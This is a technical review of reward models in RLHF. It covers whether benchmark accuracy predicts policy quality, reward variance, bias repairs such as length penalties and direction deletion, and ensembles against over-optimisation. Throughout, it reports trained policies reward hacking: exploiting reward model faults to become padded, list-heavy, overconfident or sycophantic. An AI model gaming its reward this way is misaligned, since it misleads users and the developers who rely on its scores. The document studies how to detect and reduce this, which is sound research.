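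Developers can test for known faults, as RewardHackBench does with its deliberate flaws, but a fixed set of answers can't rule out a fault that none of those answers triggers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that even the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 can score meaningless text above good answers.

### The accuracy paradox

An early experiment suggested that higher accuracy could even be a disadvantage. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for different numbers of steps, so their accuracies varied (from 64% to 77% for factuality, for example). They then used these reward models to train T5 language models, which are small by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, whether the reward was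 for relevance, factuality or completeness.

The evidence for this paradox is weak. Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three more reward models, whose accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%. These judges were almost exactly as accurate as the best reward models being tested, so a policy could win by exploiting the judges' mistakes. Training results also vary from run to run, so if accuracy helped only a little, the most accurate of many reward models would often lose to another by chance.

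Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, and that the best ones gave the policy more varied scores. But the best reward model's scores varied more than the most accurate one's only for relevance and completeness, and varied less for factuality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions more broadly whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts how good the resulting policy will be.

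### A reward that barely varies teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why an accurate reward model can be a poor one to train with. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If all the answers get nearly the same score, training progresses slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

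The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number for each answer. The higher the number, the more likely the answer. The rate at which the average score rises with the number for answer y is

slope = π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

Suppose the policy writes two answers equally often. If they score 1 and 0, the slope for the better answer is 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the slope is 0.005, fifty times smaller, even though the reward model ranks the answers correctly in both cases.

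Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the average score, over the answers the policy actually writes. In the simple case, the squares of all the slopes add up to at most this variance, so a low variance forces every slope to be small. For ordinary language models, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

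variance^(−1/3)

All else equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. This applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The minimum time is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but developers usually put reward models on a common scale already. Even then, a policy can learn slowly if the scores differ mainly on answers it rarely writes. Suppose a reward model gives nonsense −10 and every fluent answer between 0.98 and 1.02. The range is wide, but a policy that never writes nonsense gets almost no guidance from these scores. A policy that writes nonsense half the time would learn quickly from them. A reward model's usefulness for training therefore depends on the policy, which benchmarks don't take into account. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide each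 score by the spread of scores for that prompt. This should offset part of the slowdown, but it also magnifies small errors in the scores.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the simple kind of policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives a single excellent answer a far higher score than the rest and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The proof shows that such reward models exist, not that they are common. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable because it makes reward hacking less likely. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, since only the order of the scores matters.

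### Accuracy on whose answers?

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other chat models. They also made a second version of the gold model that keeps the same ranking but has smaller gaps between the scores. The table shows three of the five trained reward models and both versions of the gold model.

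| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first two passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward. With longer training, the gain from a learned reward model levelled off sooner, and the gold reward could start to fall.

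After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. This is weak evidence that variance matters far more, because the correlations cover only six reward models, and one of those is the squeezed gold model, which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

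The two accuracy columns are more useful to a developer choosing a reward model. Of the five trained models, the one trained on none of the policy's answers was the most accurate on other chat models' answers, the kind benchmarks use, but the least accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to score during the policy's training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

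High variance can't make up for low accuracy either. A second experiment compared four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91. The lowest-scoring model had the highest variance for every policy tested. Policies trained on it gained the most proxy reward, but this didn't carry over to the gold reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

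Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts best-of-n results. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in seven tests, in subjects such as maths, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87, so benchmark scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in quality.

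This is good evidence, though only for light optimisation. Best-of-16 shifts the policy by at most 1.8 nats, and in the example above, reward model A still does better than chance at that point. The 113 reward models also ranged from very poor to very good, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range than among the leading models alone.

The benchmark was much less predictive of results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with PPO. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

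| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine based on Tulu, trained on familiar prompts | 50 to 69 | 48 to 54 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three based on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6 to 42 | 21 to 50 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two based on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 66 to 67 | 49 to 50 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three based on Llama Instruct | 69 to 73 | 55 to 56 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

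The reward models in the last row had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most about two points. Llama Instruct and Tulu both come from the same version of Llama 3.1 8B, but a reward model based on one worked badly for a policy based on the other. A weaker KL penalty didn't remove the gap. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score brought no benefit, and the best policy came from the one with the second-lowest score.

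Malik and colleagues conclude that a decent benchmark score is necessary for reinforcement learning but not sufficient. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model and apply it to their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The advice is sensible, though it is based on only one policy and three mismatched reward models. The experiment also doesn't show why the mismatch mattered. The Llama-based reward models may have given Tulu's answers scores that varied too little, or they may have ranked those answers badly.

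The researchers also reported the best point of each PPO run. That is a fair way to measure how much a reward model can improve a policy, but it hides over-optimisation. A policy that reached 60 and then collapsed would look the same in the table as one that stayed at 60.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with different reward models. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top answer to every prompt with a lower-ranked one, and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and collected 12,190 votes.

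Frick and colleagues also published how accurately the reward models predicted earlier Arena votes. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, their summary of the project, lists the results for hard prompts. The table shows these results next to the trained policies' Arena scores, which have a margin of error of about ten points.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on hard prompts | Policy's Arena score |
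|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | 66.6% | 1,216 |
| Athene | 8 billion | 64.6% | 1,209 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 62.1% | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 59.1% | 1,200 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 60.6% | 1,189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 1,178 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 62.4% | 1,176 |
| Skywork, from Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 56.6% | 1,173 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 61.0% | 1,173 |
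| Nemotron | 340 billion | 59.3% | 1,172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, failed to improve the policy. The smaller InternLM2 model did clearly better than the larger one. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means people would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their whole benchmark and the Arena results, and accuracy on human votes was the best predictor. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. But the researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, and differences among top scorers may be mostly luck or tuning to the test, so this doesn't show that RewardBench is misleading in general. The 0.77 is also uncertain, because with nine reward models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, before allowing for the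 many measures the researchers tried.

A reward model's result in its weakest category predicted the Arena score better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. An average can hide such a weakness, as it does for reward model A.

Accuracy on human votes can also hide a length bias. A baseline that prefers the longer answer scored 59.8% on the hard prompts, ahead of five reward models. One of the five was OffsetBias, which was used to train the fourth-best policy. On questions with checkable answers, the length baseline averaged 46%, below chance, while OffsetBias scored 64%.

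Like the best-of-16 experiment, this one involved little optimisation. Each reward model judged a single batch of answers from the starting policy, so the policy could not search for faults over many rounds. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO might give different results. They did find over-optimisation in a separate test, where reward models chose among up to 32 programs. As the number of programs grew, many reward models began to pick worse ones.

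### What a user can conclude from a score

A very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, since the ones trained on reversed labels did badly at everything. A reward model that scores high on a test like RewardBench 2 will probably give useful results in best-of-n with about a dozen samples, on tasks like those in the benchmark. A difference of a point or two between reward models means little.

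A high benchmark score is enough to shortlist a reward model for reinforcement learning, but the developer then needs to test it on answers from the policy it will train. Three hundred labelled pairs would measure its accuracy on those answers to within about six percentage points, and the same answers would show whether its scores vary enough to train the policy. Neither check covers the answers the policy will write later in training, or rare answers with extreme scores. An easy way to look for the rare ones is to sample many answers to each prompt and read the one with the highest score. If the developer did this for reward model A, with 64 answers to each of twenty prompts, about sixteen of the twenty top answers would contain the odd phrase.

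## Does removing a known bias solve the problem?

Removing a known bias doesn't reliably solve the problem. Developers can often remove a reward model's preference for a particular feature, and the repaired model then does better on tests of that feature. But a policy trained on the repaired model's scores may exploit a different feature, or lose some good quality that tended to accompany the original one. The outcome depends partly on the policy, so testing the reward model on prepared answers can't predict it.

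### Changing the data or the architecture

Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs from their data until length no longer predicted the winner, but this also lowered accuracy. *RRM* (2025), short for robust reward model, adds pairs instead. Some match an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt, and the on-topic answer always wins. Others match two off-topic answers and count as ties. Long answers then lose about as often as they win, so length alone predicts little.

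This works for features that have nothing to do with the prompt. Agreement with the user is harder to correct this way, because whether an answer agrees depends on what the user said. An answer taken from another prompt rarely agrees or disagrees with this user, so the added pairs contain little evidence against flattery.

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two output layers and trains the sum of their scores to predict the labellers' choices. Training also pushes one layer's score to follow length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length layer and train the policy on the other. But if longer answers are more informative, discarding the length layer may also remove some of the signal about how informative an answer is.

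### Subtracting a penalty for length

A length penalty needs no retraining. Shinoda and colleagues tested a common version:

new score = old score − 0.001 × number of characters

A simple length penalty subtracts one point from an answer's score for each extra thousand characters, whatever they contain. The researchers compared this penalty with a correction that estimates from the data how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate. They also tested their own method, which finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and two other surface features, then holds each of those neurons at its median value. This alters fewer than 2% of the neurons.

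The table gives FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs.

| Repair to FsfairX | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

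The estimated correction left overall accuracy unchanged but reversed the bias, so the reward model did badly when the more elaborate answer was better. A developer who looked only at the hard pairs would have seen a 30-point gain. The neuron repair avoided this trade-off on FsfairX mainly because it changed very little.

Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on labels from the reward models. When GRM supplied the labels, the length penalty shortened a Llama 3 8B policy's answers by 28%. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.5% to 44.5% with the benchmark's length correction, but fell from 47.5% to 40.2% without it. Whether the penalty helped depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers one considers a mistake. The neuron repair instead raised both win rates, to 41.9% with the correction and 50.1% without it, about level with a policy trained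 on labels from an unrepaired 70-billion-parameter reward model. The gains were smaller for a Gemma 2 9B policy, and its uncorrected win rate fell slightly when GRM supplied the labels.

### Deleting a direction

Fein and colleagues looked for the length signal in the hidden state that feeds the reward model's final layer. They took the short and long correct solutions from their maths test and averaged the hidden states of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that points from short solutions towards long ones. They then changed every hidden state h to

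h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the hidden state extends along p. With α = 1, which they used for length, the formula removes that part completely and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. If the final layer multiplies the hidden state by weights w, the new score is

new score = old score − α(p·h)(w·p)

The correction is large only if the answer has a lot of the feature and the final layer gives that feature a lot of weight.

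Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, length and quality, which the reward model weights by 0.5 and 1. A short correct solution (1, 2) scores 2.5, and a long wrong one (5, 1) scores 3.5. If p is (1, 0), the deletion sets the length to zero, the scores become 2 and 1, and the correct solution scores higher.

Real directions often mix length with other qualities. If the long solutions also explained their steps better, p might be (0.8, 0.6). Two answers of equal length, (1, 2) and (1, 1), would then score one point apart before the repair but only 0.4 apart after it, even though length bias did not contribute to the gap.

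In practice, removing the length bias lowered accuracy only slightly. For DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction also worked on the newer reward models, which favored shorter responses.

A repair using a second direction, from direct answers to hedged ones, reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. Afterward, all five reward models scored the direct version higher on questions they could answer correctly and the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. This is closer to the ideal than scoring hedged answers higher on every question.

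The method could not reduce harmful agreement with the user without also reducing useful agreement. This makes sense because a direction for agreement contains no information about whether the user is right. The method also had trouble correcting for resemblance to a particular language model's style.

### Shorter answers, more confidence, less accuracy

These results mostly concern scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what a length penalty does to a policy during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against the Llama-based Skywork reward model, which has 8 billion parameters. The reward was

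reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each value, with different random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
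| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |

With the penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, as intended. It also became more confident, its confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right, and it got many more open-ended questions wrong. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

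Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this effect, in which correcting one feature shifts the optimisation onto another. Hedging is probably the link here. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so with λ at 8, leaving it out gains roughly 0.7 points. The reward model probably adds to that gain, since Fein and colleagues had found that it strongly prefers direct answers.

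The experiment is well controlled, but its explanation is less certain than its result. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and nothing shows that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy. The policy may have dropped useful reasoning along with the padding. The experiment also used a penalty strength chosen in advance instead of one fitted to a measured bias. The Skywork model already marked down long correct maths solutions, so the penalty may have made an existing fault worse in some tasks.

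### Why the pressure moves

A penalty leaves the rest of the score in place, and the policy still gains by raising it. The features of its answers are also correlated, so a change in the reward for one shifts the others. In the simplest case, length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. At the optimum under a KL penalty, average confidence shifts by

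(w_conf × var(conf) + w_len × cov(conf, len)) / β

where w_conf and w_len are the weights, var is the variance, and cov is the covariance, which is negative if the policy's longer answers tend to be less confident. Setting w_len to zero repairs the length bias perfectly. It also deletes the second term, which changes how confident the policy becomes even though the weight on confidence is the same as before.

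Suppose β and both variances are 1, w_len is 1, and w_conf is 0.5. The table shows the same repair applied to three starting policies.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Shift in confidence before the repair | Shift after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

In the first policy, the reward for length had kept confidence low because hedged answers are longer, so removing that reward raises confidence. In the third policy, removing it makes confidence rise less than it would have with the reward in place.

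If a policy's longer answers are more accurate because they contain more working, rewarding length also raises accuracy, and removing that reward loses that gain.

Penalizing one feature may not noticeably change another that is correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, the policy gave in to users about as often with a length penalty as without it, even though the penalty could have encouraged flattery by favoring shorter answers.

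### What fixed answers cannot reveal

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by two questions: whether the policy's answers got better, and whether some other spurious feature changed.

| Quality of the policy's answers | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
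| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell these outcomes apart. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair, the true measure of quality and the test answers the same, but uses four different starting policies. These lead respectively to a success, an improvement with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. Since nothing in the test has changed, any figure calculated from it is the same in all four cases.

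A fixed test lacks information about which features go together in the writing of the policy that will be trained. Adding more test answers, a section for every known bias, or even perfect knowledge of each answer's quality wouldn't supply it. For all three policies in the table of covariances above, a fixed test would give the same result, showing that the weight on length is gone and the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

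The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Fixed tests have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite the experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, where the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality reached 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But a correlation of that size across many reward models doesn't guarantee that a particular repair works.

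A second theorem describes a test that would be enough to distinguish the possible outcomes of a repair. A developer would optimise one policy against the original score and another against the repaired one, then compare the average quality of their answers and the average level of every other spurious feature. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes. The test requires a true measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features, and nobody has either. With a partial list, a developer can conclude at most that the bias has not moved to anything on the list.

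### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish a successful repair by this standard. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting; for two of these, the fall appeared in the reviewers' own re-tests. Another twelve measured an optimised policy and found improvement, but did not track other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether the policy's answers improved. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

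The standard is strict, so a repair that hasn't met it may still work. The re-tests are stronger evidence against the repairs. They used best-of-n to test two repairs on five reward models. One was the estimated length correction that Shinoda and colleagues had tried. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n selects among answers to a single prompt, and within single prompts all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before the correction. On maths problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers.

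The other repair, deleting the direction, improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. That is a better record than the review's headline suggests, though the repair still did some harm. For DeBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but this correlation is also pooled across prompts, so the drop doesn't establish that the bias disappeared within each prompt.

For future repairs, Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following test:

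- Optimise at least two starting policies from different model families against the repaired score, with best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning.
- Measure how their length, confidence and sycophancy change, as well as whether their answers are correct.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after the repair, because shrinking the scores has the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty.
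- If quality falls, repeat the test with weaker versions of the repair. If one of them improves quality, the original was merely too strong. If none does, the repair removed something useful.

Whoever judges correctness should also be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same preferences would miss the same faults.

### A repair that comes close to passing

The best case for repair so far comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*. Their method changes only the weights of the final layer and covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. For each feature it finds a direction C in the hidden states that varies with the feature, and changes the weights to

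w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1 and the same direction, this gives exactly the same scores as deleting the direction from the hidden state. The method differs from simple deletion in how it chooses the direction, the strength and the features. It learns the directions from ordinary preference pairs and from answers rewritten to have more or less of a feature. It then picks the strength λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than two points. For each new dataset, it ranks the features by how much the scores depend on them and combines up to four edits. This step uses the answers and their scores but not the labellers' choices.

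The table shows average accuracy for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models further with an adapted version of RRM.

| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena pairs where style and preference conflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, superficial features | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

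Choosing the features separately for each dataset helped on two of the three tests. A single edit chosen this way gained 15.7 points on the Arena pairs and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 10.1 and 1.0 for the edit that had worked best on the original data. On RM-Bench, the edit chosen on the original data did slightly better.

The first two tests favour overcorrection. The plainer answer is better in their pairs, so a reward model that penalised length and formatting would do very well. On the Arena pairs, the method set the strength of the length edit to 1.5 for the smallest reward model, and any value above 1 reverses the score's dependence on that direction. The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, but the tables contain no results for RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the estimated length correction made results worse.

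Liu, Miao and colleagues did train two policies from different families against a repaired reward model, the 7-billion-parameter RM-Mistral, using GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Trained against | Quality, out of 10 | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Not yet trained | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
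| Qwen3 4B | Repaired reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Not yet trained | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Repaired reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

For both policies, the repair prevented most or all of the growth in length, and judged quality stayed level or rose. Sycophancy also fell, but the differences were only four and eight answers on 100 prompts. The experiment meets most of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, because it used two starting policies and an independent judge and tracked more than one feature.

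The judge was also instructed to flag claims made with more certainty than the evidence supports, but Liu, Miao and colleagues report no figures for this and did not test factual accuracy separately. This leaves a gap because overconfidence and wrong answers to open questions were the two harms that appeared when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

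## Do ensembles, penalties and fresh labels prevent over-optimisation?

Ensembles, penalties and fresh labels can all reduce over-optimisation, but none prevents it in general. Unlike fixes for single biases, they don't require a developer to know in advance which feature a policy will exploit. But an ensemble fails when its members make the same mistake, a penalty doesn't make the score more accurate, and fresh labels repeat whatever mistakes the labellers make.

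### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models, often five, that a developer trains on the same preference data with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. The models can still disagree about an unfamiliar answer, and the developer treats that disagreement as a warning.

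Training the policy still requires one reward per answer, so the developer has to combine the scores. Suppose three reward models score a sound answer and a hacked one with a phrase that inflates only model 1's score.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| Hacked | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.01 |

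The mean ranks the hacked answer higher because one large error outweighs two low scores. Using the minimum, or the mean minus half the variance, ranks the sound answer higher. The minimum works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the bad answer, but it also marks down any good answer that a single member underrates.

The minimum also needs the scores to have a common zero point, which rankings don't provide. Suppose model 1 scores every answer to this prompt 5 points lower. It fits the rankings equally well, but its scores are now −3 for the sound answer and 0 for the hacked one. The minimum is then −3 for the sound answer and 0 for the hacked one, so the hacked answer wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small term to the loss:

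0.01 × (r_w + r_l)²

This pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. The mean doesn't need the correction, since a constant shifts it equally for every answer to the prompt.

### Five reward models from one starting point

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested ensembles in an open version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the labels, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against either one proxy or an ensemble of five. They did this with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between people.

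In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold reward didn't fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the variance rule, even with 12,500 answers per prompt and noisy labels. Using the mean prevented over-optimisation with clean labels but not with noisy ones. At the end of the search, the ensembles' gold reward was up to about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These figures overstate the benefit of an ensemble when the search is stopped at the right time, because a single proxy's gold reward may have peaked long before the 12,500th answer.

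PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, it over-optimised even the two cautious ensembles, though less than it did a single proxy. With the ensembles, a KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented this without noticeably reducing performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Ensembles also helped with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and with more data, so their benefit is not limited to small proxies.

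### Reward models with different pretraining

All members of an ensemble in that experiment started from the same pretrained language model. To find out whether this matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of text each was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one about Reddit summaries and the other about a chatbot's helpfulness.

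The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For the largest summary models, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The reward models differed far more on answers that optimisation had selected. In one test, each model picked the summary it scored highest out of 64, and the other models then scored that summary. The table shows the other models' score gain over a random summary as a share of the choosing model's own gain.

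| Parameters | Other models with the same pretraining | Other models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 94% | 80% |
| 770 million | 92% | 74% |
| 3 billion | 89% | 76% |

At 3 billion parameters, two reward models with the same pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 only 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. Larger models disagree no less than smaller ones, so on this measure the fragility isn't confined to small models. Part of the high score each model gives its chosen summary is error, and models with the same pretraining share much of that error.

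The more varied ensembles also gave better results. A larger T5 reward model judged the summary that each reward model or ensemble picked from 64 candidates against the starting policy's ordinary output. Summaries picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Using more cautious rules instead of the mean made little difference.

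The ensembles differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. The next table shows the judge's average score for the policy's summaries as the researchers lowered the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores matter. Each ensemble averages its members' scores.

| Reward used | 220 million parameters each | 770 million each | 3 billion each |
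|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.46 → −1.78 | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.59 → 1.73 |
| Five, same pretraining | −0.46 → −1.31 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 2.09 → 2.36 |
| Five, different pretraining | −0.34 → −0.82 | 1.85 → 2.04 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, harder optimisation made the summaries worse with every type of ensemble. At 770 million parameters, the summaries kept improving only with the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, and they ended up better than those from a single 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of five very small reward models led to much worse summaries than a single 770-million-parameter model, even though the five had more parameters in total.

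Pretraining five language models takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that need less give up some of the variety. In its review of earlier work, *UMM-RM* (2025) lists ensembles that put several output layers on one shared model, ensembles that add a small set of trainable weights to the shared model for each member (a technique called LoRA), and methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than those that varied only the output layer. All of these methods normally start from one pretrained model, so errors from its pretraining remain.

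### Faults that every member shares

In the opening example, only model 1 overrated the hacked answer. If all three models had overrated it, with scores of 5.0, 4.8 and 5.1, it would rank first under the mean, the minimum and the variance rule.

Eisenstein and colleagues found faults like this in all three of their tasks. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In the third task, which rewarded consistency with a news article, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

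Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models can't have learned to prefer lists simply from how often they appeared in each. They may have inherited the preference from pretraining or learned it from something that accompanies lists. Different seeds gave the models different starting weights and different samples of text, but the text came from the same source and the preference data from the same dataset.

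The evidence on lists is less conclusive than the evidence on length. Only three of the five reward models produced a policy that wrote lists about half the time when used alone, and the researchers tracked these features only for the ensemble that averages scores. A more cautious rule for combining scores might have limited the lists. It would have been less likely to limit the length of summaries, which increased whichever reward model was used.

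### Why the two experiments disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce reward hacking. The type of ensemble doesn't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used the less varied type, which would be expected to work less well.

The labels probably explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold reward model and added random errors. Human labels also contain systematic preferences, which every ensemble member can learn. The second team also trained for longer, with 20,000 steps of reinforcement learning against 3,000, though the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison.

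The teams also measured over-optimisation differently. Coste and colleagues reported none if the gold reward stayed level, but if a gold model rewards lists, its scores won't reveal a policy's drift towards them. Eisenstein and colleagues read the answers and counted features. They also used a second judge, PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on the preference data, and it detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge that was.

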